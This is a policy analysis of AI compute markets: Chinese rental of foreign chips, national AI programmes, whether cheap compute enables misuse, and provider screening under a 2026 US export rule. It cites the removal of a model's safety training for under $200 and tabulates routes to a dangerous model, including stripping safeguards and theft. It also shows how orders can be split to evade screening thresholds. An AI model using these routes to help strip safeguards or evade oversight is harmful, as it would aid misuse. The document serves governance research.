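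The same mismatch existed in the summer of 2025. Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, launched its Kimi K2 model the same month as the Reuters report, and within days it acknowledged complaints that the model was slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* attributes the slowness to a shortage of chips for inference, or running finished models, and adds that DeepSeek reportedly delayed a release to avoid the same problem. Inference doesn't require one huge cluster, but the idle data centres still didn't solve the problem. A large model needs servers with enough memory and software written for their chips, and users notice a slow connection.

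Chinese-made chips were a poor alternative for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the supply was spread across many developers and that the chips tended to have high defect rates. Huawei's output was also small. ServerNews cites a later Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China's prospects depend on whether it can concentrate enough compute in at least one laboratory.

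### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Leading Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they couldn't get at home. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s in peak 16-bit speed, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten months on them. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity for five to seven years.

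Smaller laboratories seem to have done the same. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The United States bans exports of these chips to China, so if DePue is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled them.

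Singh also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute's total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute from foreign clouds. ServerNews puts the rented share at the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million in 2026 (22%) and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027 (32%). The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* gives 23% for 2026, so "a quarter" is rounded up.

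Other estimates give quite different shares. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from another think tank, uses reports of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents to calculate that they would add about 60% to the compute China has otherwise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, based on chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access, and estimated that more than a third was rented. By November, using a new model, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at about a fifth. The table includes totals and quantities calculated from the published shares.

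| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IAPS, 2026 | 0.67 million | about 1.8 million | about 38% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | over 0.9 million | 2.7 million | more than a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | about 6 million | about a fifth |

The estimates of rented compute are within a factor of two, but the totals differ more than threefold, so most of the disagreement is about how many chips China has at home. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so that estimate would fit only the lowest total in the table.

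If many of the chips in China are idle, rented chips' share of the installed total also understates how much Chinese developers rely on renting. For example, if half of the domestic chips in the Institute for Progress total were idle and all the rented ones were working, rented chips would supply 36% of the compute in use. Rented chips also tend to be in larger clusters, and ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models, though it calls its numbers illustrative.

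Almost all of the overseas compute that ChinaTalk could trace to sites with Chinese tenants was at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. This made the tenants vulnerable when the United States restricted such rentals in November 2026. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes neoclouds in the region trying to sell their excess capacity to American customers. Z.ai had reportedly postponed model releases because it had lost access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Asian providers now had spare Nvidia chips that a Chinese laboratory needed, but a lower price wouldn't let the laboratory rent them. The chips had also become more expensive, with a B300 renting for $7.19 an hour, 58% more than 12 months earlier.

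### What a national programme needs besides chips

Most governments have much less compute than China and no leading laboratories. Some want their own models because they can lose access to foreign ones. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored international access to one of them on 1 July.

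Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. They consider frontier training out of reach for states starting with little or nothing.

A state needs more than chips to train a frontier-scale model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and grid and cooling equipment can take years to arrive. The state also needs good training data and researchers who know how to manage a large training run. Many countries lack these researchers and couldn't hire enough of them, particularly because leading laboratories pay so well.

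The price of electricity is a smaller obstacle than a five-year wait for a grid connection. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. Grok 4's training run used about 310 gigawatt-hours, so paying 16 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 would add about $25 million, or 5% of the run's estimated cost.

A state also has to protect the finished model. Leicht warns in *Cut Off* that many countries haven't begun to think about securing their data centres against theft of a model's parameters. Cheap chips could increase the risk of theft if a government bought a cluster before it had the staff to guard it.

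### The Emirati and European programmes

The United Arab Emirates has one of the best-funded AI programmes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has agreed a framework with the United States for a 5-gigawatt campus. The campus's capacity would be 40 times the average power of Grok 4's training run. In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

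The Emirates' best-known models, the Falcon family, are much smaller than that campus would allow. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which it rented from Amazon. Training on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4. The country could train a large model before it had a giant data centre of its own, but it depended on an American cloud provider.

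The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. If one of them had B200s and used them all for a single run, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about 45 days. But public data centres usually have many users, and few would want to wait six weeks. The leading AI companies will also have moved to larger training runs by the time the sites open. Musk's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 current-generation chips.

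Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest goals for states without frontier developers. They say a domestic system for running open-weight or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. They also say that a determined state can always build "last year's model", because the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls so quickly.

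A government that spent about $80 million on a cluster like DeepSeek's to run models for its ministries could in principle also use it for a training run the size of V3's. But it would have to move its users elsewhere for two months and find a team as capable as DeepSeek's.

### Buying chips compared with renting them

Renting the chips for a single training run the size of Grok 4's, at the contract prices of October 2025, would cost about a tenth as much as buying them. Buying makes sense only if the chips stay busy afterwards. In its analysis of the South-East Asian boom, the investment bank Natixis cites a model in which a B200 cluster bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. China's local data centres were far below that level. A government can cover such losses for longer than a company can, but its chips still lose value while they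 sit idle.

Renting carries a higher risk of losing access. Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle called off the deal in early November, before the new rule existed, after American officials raised concerns. Lenders had already begun to account for this risk. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* reports that lenders sought higher upfront payments and large termination fees in recent loans for chips meant for Chinese customers. In one proposed loan, the operator would have to repay everything early if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list. A politically exposed customer may therefore pay more than the market rent even in a glut.

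Buying chips doesn't remove the dependence either, because the seller's government can block the sale. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and American officials returned the applications without acting on them. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments. An owner can keep using its existing chips, but without new ones its cluster will fall behind.

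A government can limit both risks by owning a small cluster for essential services and renting a large one for occasional training runs. It should regularly save the partly trained model at home so that it keeps the work already done if the lease is cancelled, though it would still need another large cluster to finish the run.

### Which states a price fall would help

Cheaper compute would most help governments that mainly lack money. The European Union, for example, can legally buy advanced chips and already has a developer, Mistral, that has trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4. If prices halved, a hardware budget that now buys 100,000 chips for a site would buy 200,000. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, doubling the chips would keep Europe from falling behind for about five more months, provided it had enough power to run them.

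The Gulf states would gain less access from a price fall because they can already afford frontier-scale clusters. They are short of researchers, and they need American permission for the chips.

China has money, researchers and power, and its main problem is also getting permission. Cheaper Nvidia chips in Malaysia won't help its laboratories if they can't rent them. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of China's rented compute that the United States actually cuts off puts China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The effect on its models may be smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, partly because their developers learn from the outputs of stronger models.

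Smaller and poorer states could use cheap chips to run and adapt open-weight models, which doesn't require a large cluster or research staff. They might also find it easier to buy access to frontier models, since Leicht gives a shortage of compute as one reason developers restrict it. A glut wouldn't remove his other two reasons, security and American government control, and it could weaken his proposed remedy, in which allies offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for guaranteed access. A host country's threat to cut the power would matter less to a company with idle data centres elsewhere.

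## Judging whether the price of compute is what stops small and malicious actors

If cheap chips would help a small state run open-weight models, they would also help a criminal gang. Some people go further and argue that once compute is cheap enough, criminals, terrorists or reckless small groups could obtain AI that only large companies can build today. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes this as a downside of the access effect, because some of the actors who can newly afford a dangerous capability will be malicious. The argument holds only if the price of compute is what stops them now, which is true for some ways of getting a dangerous model but not for others.

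### What each route costs

A group could train a model from scratch, modify an open-weight model, train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, steal a model's parameters, or use a commercial service such as ChatGPT. The table shows the cost of the compute at $2.35 per H100-hour, the one-year contract rate in March 2026, and at $0.50, the hypothetical price in a deep glut.

| Route | Compute at $2.35 an hour | Compute at $0.50 an hour | What else the group needs |
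|---|---:|---:|---|
| Training from scratch at Grok 4's scale | $578 million | $123 million | About 100,000 linked chips, a large expert team, data |
| Training from scratch at GPT-4's scale | $35 million | $7 million | About 6,000 linked chips for 100 days, an experienced team, data |
| Extensively retraining an open-weight model | $1–10 million | $0.2–2 million | Specialist data and engineers |
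| Removing an open-weight model's safeguards | under $200 | under $50 | Some machine-learning skill |
| Training on a stronger model's answers | $12,000 | $2,500 | A good model to start from, access to the stronger one |
| Running a stolen model on one eight-chip server for a month | $14,000 | $3,000 | A way past the developer's security |
| Using a commercial service | None beyond the fee | None beyond the fee | An account that the provider doesn't close |

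These are rough figures for compute alone. The figure for training on a stronger model's answers uses the 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek spent on V3's post-training and excludes what the stronger model's provider would charge.

Even at $0.50 per chip-hour, the final training run alone for a model the size of Grok 4 would cost $123 million. A group would also have to rent 100,000 chips on one network for over three months without arousing suspicion.

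A training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $7 million at that price, which a rich criminal organisation might have. But if the final run took the usual 10% to 23% of development compute, the whole programme would cost roughly $30 million to $70 million. The resulting model would probably be weaker than the best ones the group could download for free. Training from scratch would make sense only if every published model lacked some ability the group wanted, for instance because developers had removed the relevant material from their training data.

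Modifying a published model is cheap at recent compute prices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, for under $200 of compute. Harmless adaptation can also be cheap. The experiments for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of how to train models to recognise unsafe prompts, took 109 hours on rented gaming cards and cost $88.60, including pilot runs, so halving the rental price would have saved about $44.

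*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, because the risks spread irreversibly after release and safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

Some harmful uses don't need a large model. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads image generators to produce unsafe pictures, trained 21 small models from scratch in about 2,581 GPU-hours. Even at $8 per GPU-hour, the models would have cost less than $1,000 each on average.

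### Groups with a few million dollars

A fall in compute rents matters more to groups that can afford substantial retraining but not a frontier-scale run. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered such a group in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled misuser with a seven-figure compute budget who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one of the same quality from scratch. They then played that role, using OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

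The retrained model still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology it was at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models. On two biology tests, Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, but this extra computation didn't improve its scores. Open-weight models have advanced since 2025, so the same budget would probably achieve more today.

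This imaginary group lacked more than compute. At the contract rents of October 2025, the chips for V3's official training would have cost $4.7 million, already within a seven-figure budget, but the group would still have needed engineers as good as DeepSeek's and the research that preceded the run. A rent of $0.50 an hour per chip would lower the chip cost to $1.4 million without making the engineers any cheaper.

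Cheap compute would mainly give such a group more attempts. $1 million buys about 430,000 H100-hours at $2.35 each, or 2 million at $0.50. A team that didn't know which retraining method would work could try almost five times as many.

A reckless start-up would gain more from cheap compute than a criminal organisation would. It can rent chips openly, hire researchers and raise money, so it resembles the newcomer with $50 million for a final run. In the case where investment collapses, that newcomer's run grew from 6% to 28% of the size of the leaders'. The start-up might cause an accident by releasing a powerful model without proper testing, and the price of compute is one of the main things stopping it from training one.

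### Small models on old chips

Fraud and propaganda need far less compute. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated what someone would need to run harmful campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri first collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open-weight language models and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests, so the models' practical usefulness may have improved less than their scores.

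Puri then studied four kinds of campaign based on real cases: email fraud against a company, propaganda from fake social media accounts, scams using cloned voices, and extortion using fake nude images. Puri estimated how much text, imagery and audio the attacker would have to generate for each, measured the compute these tasks required on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, and ran simulations that varied the assumed campaign size and models.

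Ten V100s would be enough for the upper estimate of every campaign. Puri had already raised those estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulations left out. Ten V100s cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, and American export controls don't cover them.

The propaganda campaign needs very little compute. Puri based it on about 65,000 posts by automated accounts around the Brexit referendum. A language model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write that many posts of 75 tokens each. An H100 at 5% utilisation could do this in under half an hour, which would cost about 90 cents at $2.35 an hour. A fall in the rental price to $0.50 an hour would save the propagandist about 70 cents.

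The attacker needs more than cheap chips. Puri assumes that the attacker in the email fraud case already has access to the company's email accounts, and the propaganda case is based on a campaign that used 13,000 social media accounts. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that such small models are good enough to carry out these campaigns.

Governments couldn't prevent these uses just by lowering limits on compute. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins, a normal research task, takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than writing all 65,000 posts. Puri's claim that every legitimate workload in the study needed more compute than any of the campaigns seems wrong for the smallest workloads, since Puri estimates that a day of transcription at a 20-person call centre takes at most 10¹⁴ FLOP.

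### How people have misused AI so far

Most detailed records of misuse come from companies that run commercial AI services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt at illicit distillation, involved the Fable or Mythos classes.

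Anthropic had earlier studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate their attacks rather than for their technical skill.

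OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found that misusers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. One was an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misusers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models for different parts of an operation.

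None of these users needed their own chips, because the provider supplied the compute. A glut would help them only if it made the services cheaper, and prices had already fallen far without one. Puri notes that GPT-4.1 cost about one-fifteenth as much per token as GPT-4 did in early 2023. By comparison, a fall in rents from $2.35 to $0.50 would make chips cheaper by a factor of less than five.

However, these companies can report only what they see on their own services, so they would miss someone running an open-weight model on a private computer. Puri points out that reports of AI crime rarely identify the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns that this isn't evidence of safety. If providers get better at detecting misuse, more criminals may start running models themselves, and the price of compute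 would then matter more to them.

### A laboratory trial with free access to AI

A 2025 biology trial gives some idea of which barriers remain when compute costs the user nothing, because some participants got frontier models for free. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only ordinary internet resources. The others could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

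Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or reduced the chance of success.

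These people had free use of better models than a small group could train, and almost 95% of them still failed. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more weren't clearly more likely to succeed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because they needed to see how to do the work. Cheaper compute wouldn't have given them that practical skill.

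The trial is weaker evidence about how much AI helps. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so Hong and colleagues could have missed a sizeable effect, and newer models might help more. Participants also had to work alone, while a real group might include a trained biologist. But the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to obtain.

### When running the model is the main expense

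The cost of compute could become a barrier again if models needed much more of it to answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025, Centre for the Governance of AI) considers what would happen if training compute stopped growing and developers improved performance mainly by letting models compute for longer when answering. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much compute to answer can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much in pretraining, though the gains often level off.

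If each task took 100 times as much compute, there would be less reason to steal a model, because the thief would avoid the cost of training it but would still have to pay to run it. Open-weight models would also be less useful to people without many chips, because the same number of chips could run only a hundredth as many copies.

Ord makes an exception for people who need excellent answers to only a few questions. As an invented example, suppose compute rents for $2.35 an hour, and at that rate an ordinary answer costs one cent and a much better one costs a dollar. A fraudster who wants a million of the better answers would pay $1 million instead of $10,000. If the rent fell to $0.50 an hour, the bill would drop to about $210,000. Someone with only 100 questions would pay $100 at the higher rent and $21 at the lower one, so neither price would be much of an obstacle.

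Cheap chips would therefore weaken this barrier most for people who want to use a model at scale. A budget of $10,000 a day would rent about 22 eight-chip servers at $2.35 per chip per hour, and 104 at $0.50. Even small, scattered lots of chips that are useless for frontier training would be adequate for running a model this way.

The barrier might not last even if chips stayed expensive. Ord also considers the possibility that developers will train models to give the better answers without the extra computation. If the model size needed for a given score kept falling tenfold a year, as in Puri's data, two years of progress could offset a hundredfold increase in computation.

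### How much time scarce compute buys

Limits on compute could be useful even if they only delayed misuse, because governments would have more time to prepare the defences that Pilz and colleagues recommend. Puri accepts that such limits can also reduce harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or attacks by swarms of drones.

A glut would shorten that delay. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 4 to 8 a year, a sudden drop in rents from $2.35 to $0.50 would bring that capability within a fixed budget 9 to 13 months sooner. That could matter a lot if a defence takes a year to build. But the long-term trend has a much larger effect. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. By 2029, training a model as good as the best of 2024 might cost about as much as a family car.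 A fourfold fall each year gives the same total, though Kembery warns that progress could level off.

Others think open-weight and small models have already made compute a secondary issue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may make them less safe, and recommends several layers of protection because people can remove a model's own safeguards with very little compute. Puri suggests testing models for dangerous abilities instead of judging them by compute, and protecting the materials and data that attackers need. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2024 US government report concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to restrict open weights, but that the government should prepare to act if capabilities grew.

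Cheap compute would help defenders too, for example by making it cheaper to check calls for cloned voices or scan software for weaknesses. Puri doubts this would be enough against every threat. Using AI to help design a biological weapon could be much easier than producing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population.

How long scarce compute delays misusers depends on what developers publish. The best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. After that time, a misuser could download a comparable model whatever chips cost, so cheap compute couldn't bring access forward by the full 9 to 13 months. If no developer published models with a particular dangerous ability, and all of them kept the parameters secure, a misuser might have to train one. The price of compute would then be a much more important barrier.

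## Judging whether providers short of customers would still screen them

A criminal group that had to train its own model would need far more than the ten old chips that are enough for fraud. Few groups could buy a suitable cluster, so most would have to rent one, and the provider could turn them away. But a provider with thousands of idle chips has a reason not to carefully screen a customer who wants to rent them.

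### What a check involves

Suppose an unknown Singapore company asks to rent 2,000 H100s for six months. At $2.35 an hour for each GPU, the lease is worth $20.6 million. The provider would first check the company's identity using its registration documents, the names of its directors and the account it pays from, then look for its ultimate owner. The company's only shareholder might be a British Virgin Islands holding company owned by a games company in Shenzhen. A provider that checked only the company's identity would record the customer as Singaporean.

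At 40% utilisation, the chips in an order this size could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, more than half of what it took to train GPT-4, so the provider would ask what the customer wants them for. It usually can't read a customer's code or data, but it can see whether the chips' power use and network traffic fit the answer. If the company says it wants to render video and then runs every chip at full capacity for months, it is probably training a model. The provider would also keep records of the checks and report anything suspicious, if the law designates an authority to receive such reports.

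Suppose the check costs $20,000, about 0.1% of the value of the lease, and takes two weeks. The same check on someone renting eight chips for a day would cost 44 times the rent, so screening makes most sense for large orders. The delay costs the provider much more than the fee if the chips would otherwise have been rented out at once, because two weeks' rent on 2,000 chips is about $1.6 million.

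### Proposals before November 2026

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring compute providers to check who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. The US government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt most customers and adjust it as frontier AI advanced. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim pointed out that a provider can cut off rented compute at any time, whereas a seller can't easily take back a chip. They also wanted other countries to adopt matching rules.

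The Commerce Department proposed a different scheme in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity and owners of their foreign customers, including those who rented far too little compute to train a large model. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the training reports.

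Congress worked on a third approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to remote use of chips as well as to shipments. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, which Li calls an overwhelming majority in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. But the bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If it hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

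### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, went ahead without the bill. It released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. The rule took effect three days later, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know it gives, or will give, companies based in listed places access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. The listed places are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places, so the Singapore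 company in the example would be covered.

"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it didn't know, a supplier has to get information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

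According to National Law Review (2026), a data centre that later starts giving listed-country companies this much access needs BIS's permission, even if its chips arrived years ago. The supplier must warn it of this. The rule also applies when those companies go through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it covers a customer who uses the chips to train or supply models for listed-country companies.

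Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify what BIS will consider, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time but doesn't receive a licence.

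The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer may use the compute only for that purpose, not to generate new content. But the same chips could train a language model, so the operator would have to watch how the customer uses them.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. WilmerHale notes that the limit on serving listed-country customers still applies to them.

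### How much compute falls below the threshold

An H100's TPP is 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed 12,000,000. National Law Review gives the equivalents for newer chips as 334 B200s or 223 B300s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would take

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days,

to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would take them 37 years. DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million would take only about five months, so a Chinese laboratory could still train a useful model on a cluster just under the threshold.

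WilmerHale reads the threshold as a combined total for all companies from listed countries that use a data centre, or a group of linked data centres that share work "as a unified whole". At $2.35 an hour, a site could earn about $15.6 million a year from these companies without needing a licence.

A customer could also divide its order. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rented 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and trained one model across them with DiLoCo, the method in which sites exchange updates only occasionally. If the split raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, as experiments cited by Epoch AI suggest, the laboratory could do the equivalent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about two months. BIS might consider the ten sites linked, since digital links count, but each provider would see only an order below the threshold.

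The rule also doesn't screen for dangerous customers in general. A terrorist group could rent 100,000 chips through a Canadian company without triggering it, while a Chinese company renting 800 chips to translate films would bring a foreign data centre under the rule. Data centres inside the United States aren't covered either, because, as National Law Review explains, BIS wrote the new control around exports and transfers abroad.

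### Doubts about enforcement

Part of the dispute is about whether earlier deals needed a licence. BIS argues that a 2023 rule already required one if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a foreign data centre's compute remotely, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. But BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deals contestable. WilmerHale adds that BIS may not have the legal authority for every part of the new rule, particularly since BIS had supported the bill in Congress that would have given it more power.

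BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. If so, BIS now has to enforce a rule it may not have wanted.

Providers may also lack the information they need to screen customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to ask who its customers' customers are. The operator would then have to renegotiate, and a tenant with a five-year lease has little reason to agree.

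### Why empty chips weaken screening

In a shortage, a provider loses almost nothing by turning away a doubtful customer, because someone else is waiting for the chips, but with spare capacity it may lose the whole lease. The table applies this comparison to the Singapore company's order, assuming that power and other running costs come to 35 cents per chip-hour and that the provider knows the order is illegal. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, here the lease.

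| Market | Rent per chip-hour | Chance the chips would otherwise be empty | Expected gain from accepting | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught at which refusing pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortage | $2.35 | 5% | $0.9 million | $41 million | 2% |
| Weak demand | $1.70 | 50% | $5.9 million | $30 million | 20% |
| Deep glut | $0.50 | 90% | $1.2 million | $9 million | 14% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Providers are most tempted to skip screening when the customer would pay well and few others want the chips. In a deep glut they have less to gain, because even a full data centre barely makes money. South-East Asia resembled the middle case in late November 2026, when operators there were trying to replace their Chinese tenants.

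The calculation leaves out the loss of future chip supplies and possible prison time for deliberate violations. Prison would deter a manager in any market. A ban on new chips is a serious threat to a growing provider, but much less so to one that can't rent out the chips it has. Fines also deter less as a company approaches bankruptcy, because a neocloud that already owes more than it owns can't pay a $30 million fine but still has to pay this month's interest.

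A customer rejected by one provider can also try others. Suppose every provider catches a disguised customer 90% of the time and the results are independent. If only two providers have chips available, a customer who tries both has a 19% chance of being accepted by at least one. With 20 providers, the chance is 88%. The real figure would be lower if providers all noticed the same warning signs, and higher if some of them barely checked.

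Resellers, including AI companies that sublet capacity they no longer need, weaken screening further. The data centre operator may have screened the original tenant carefully but not know about the new one. The original tenant is trying to get out of an expensive lease and has even less experience of checking customers than a neocloud does.

### Evidence from other industries and from Megaspeed

No study appears to have measured whether compute providers screen less carefully when they have spare capacity. The closest evidence comes from other industries.

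*Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, by Giovanni Dell'Ariccia, Deniz Igan and Luc Laeven, found that in the American mortgage market before the 2008 crash, existing banks became less strict about whom they lent to when large new lenders entered their area. They did so even though a bank can lose its own money on a bad borrower. A compute provider has less reason to be careful, because it still gets its rent if a customer builds a weapon. However, the banks relaxed their standards during a boom, whereas the providers considered here would be short of customers.

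*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a 2013 study by Victor Bennett and colleagues, used 28 million vehicle emissions tests to examine a similar problem, in which customers want a lenient check. Testing stations with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. But Bennett and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where firms can't compete freely on price. Compute providers can, so a neocloud with idle chips may lower its rental prices before it loosens its screening.

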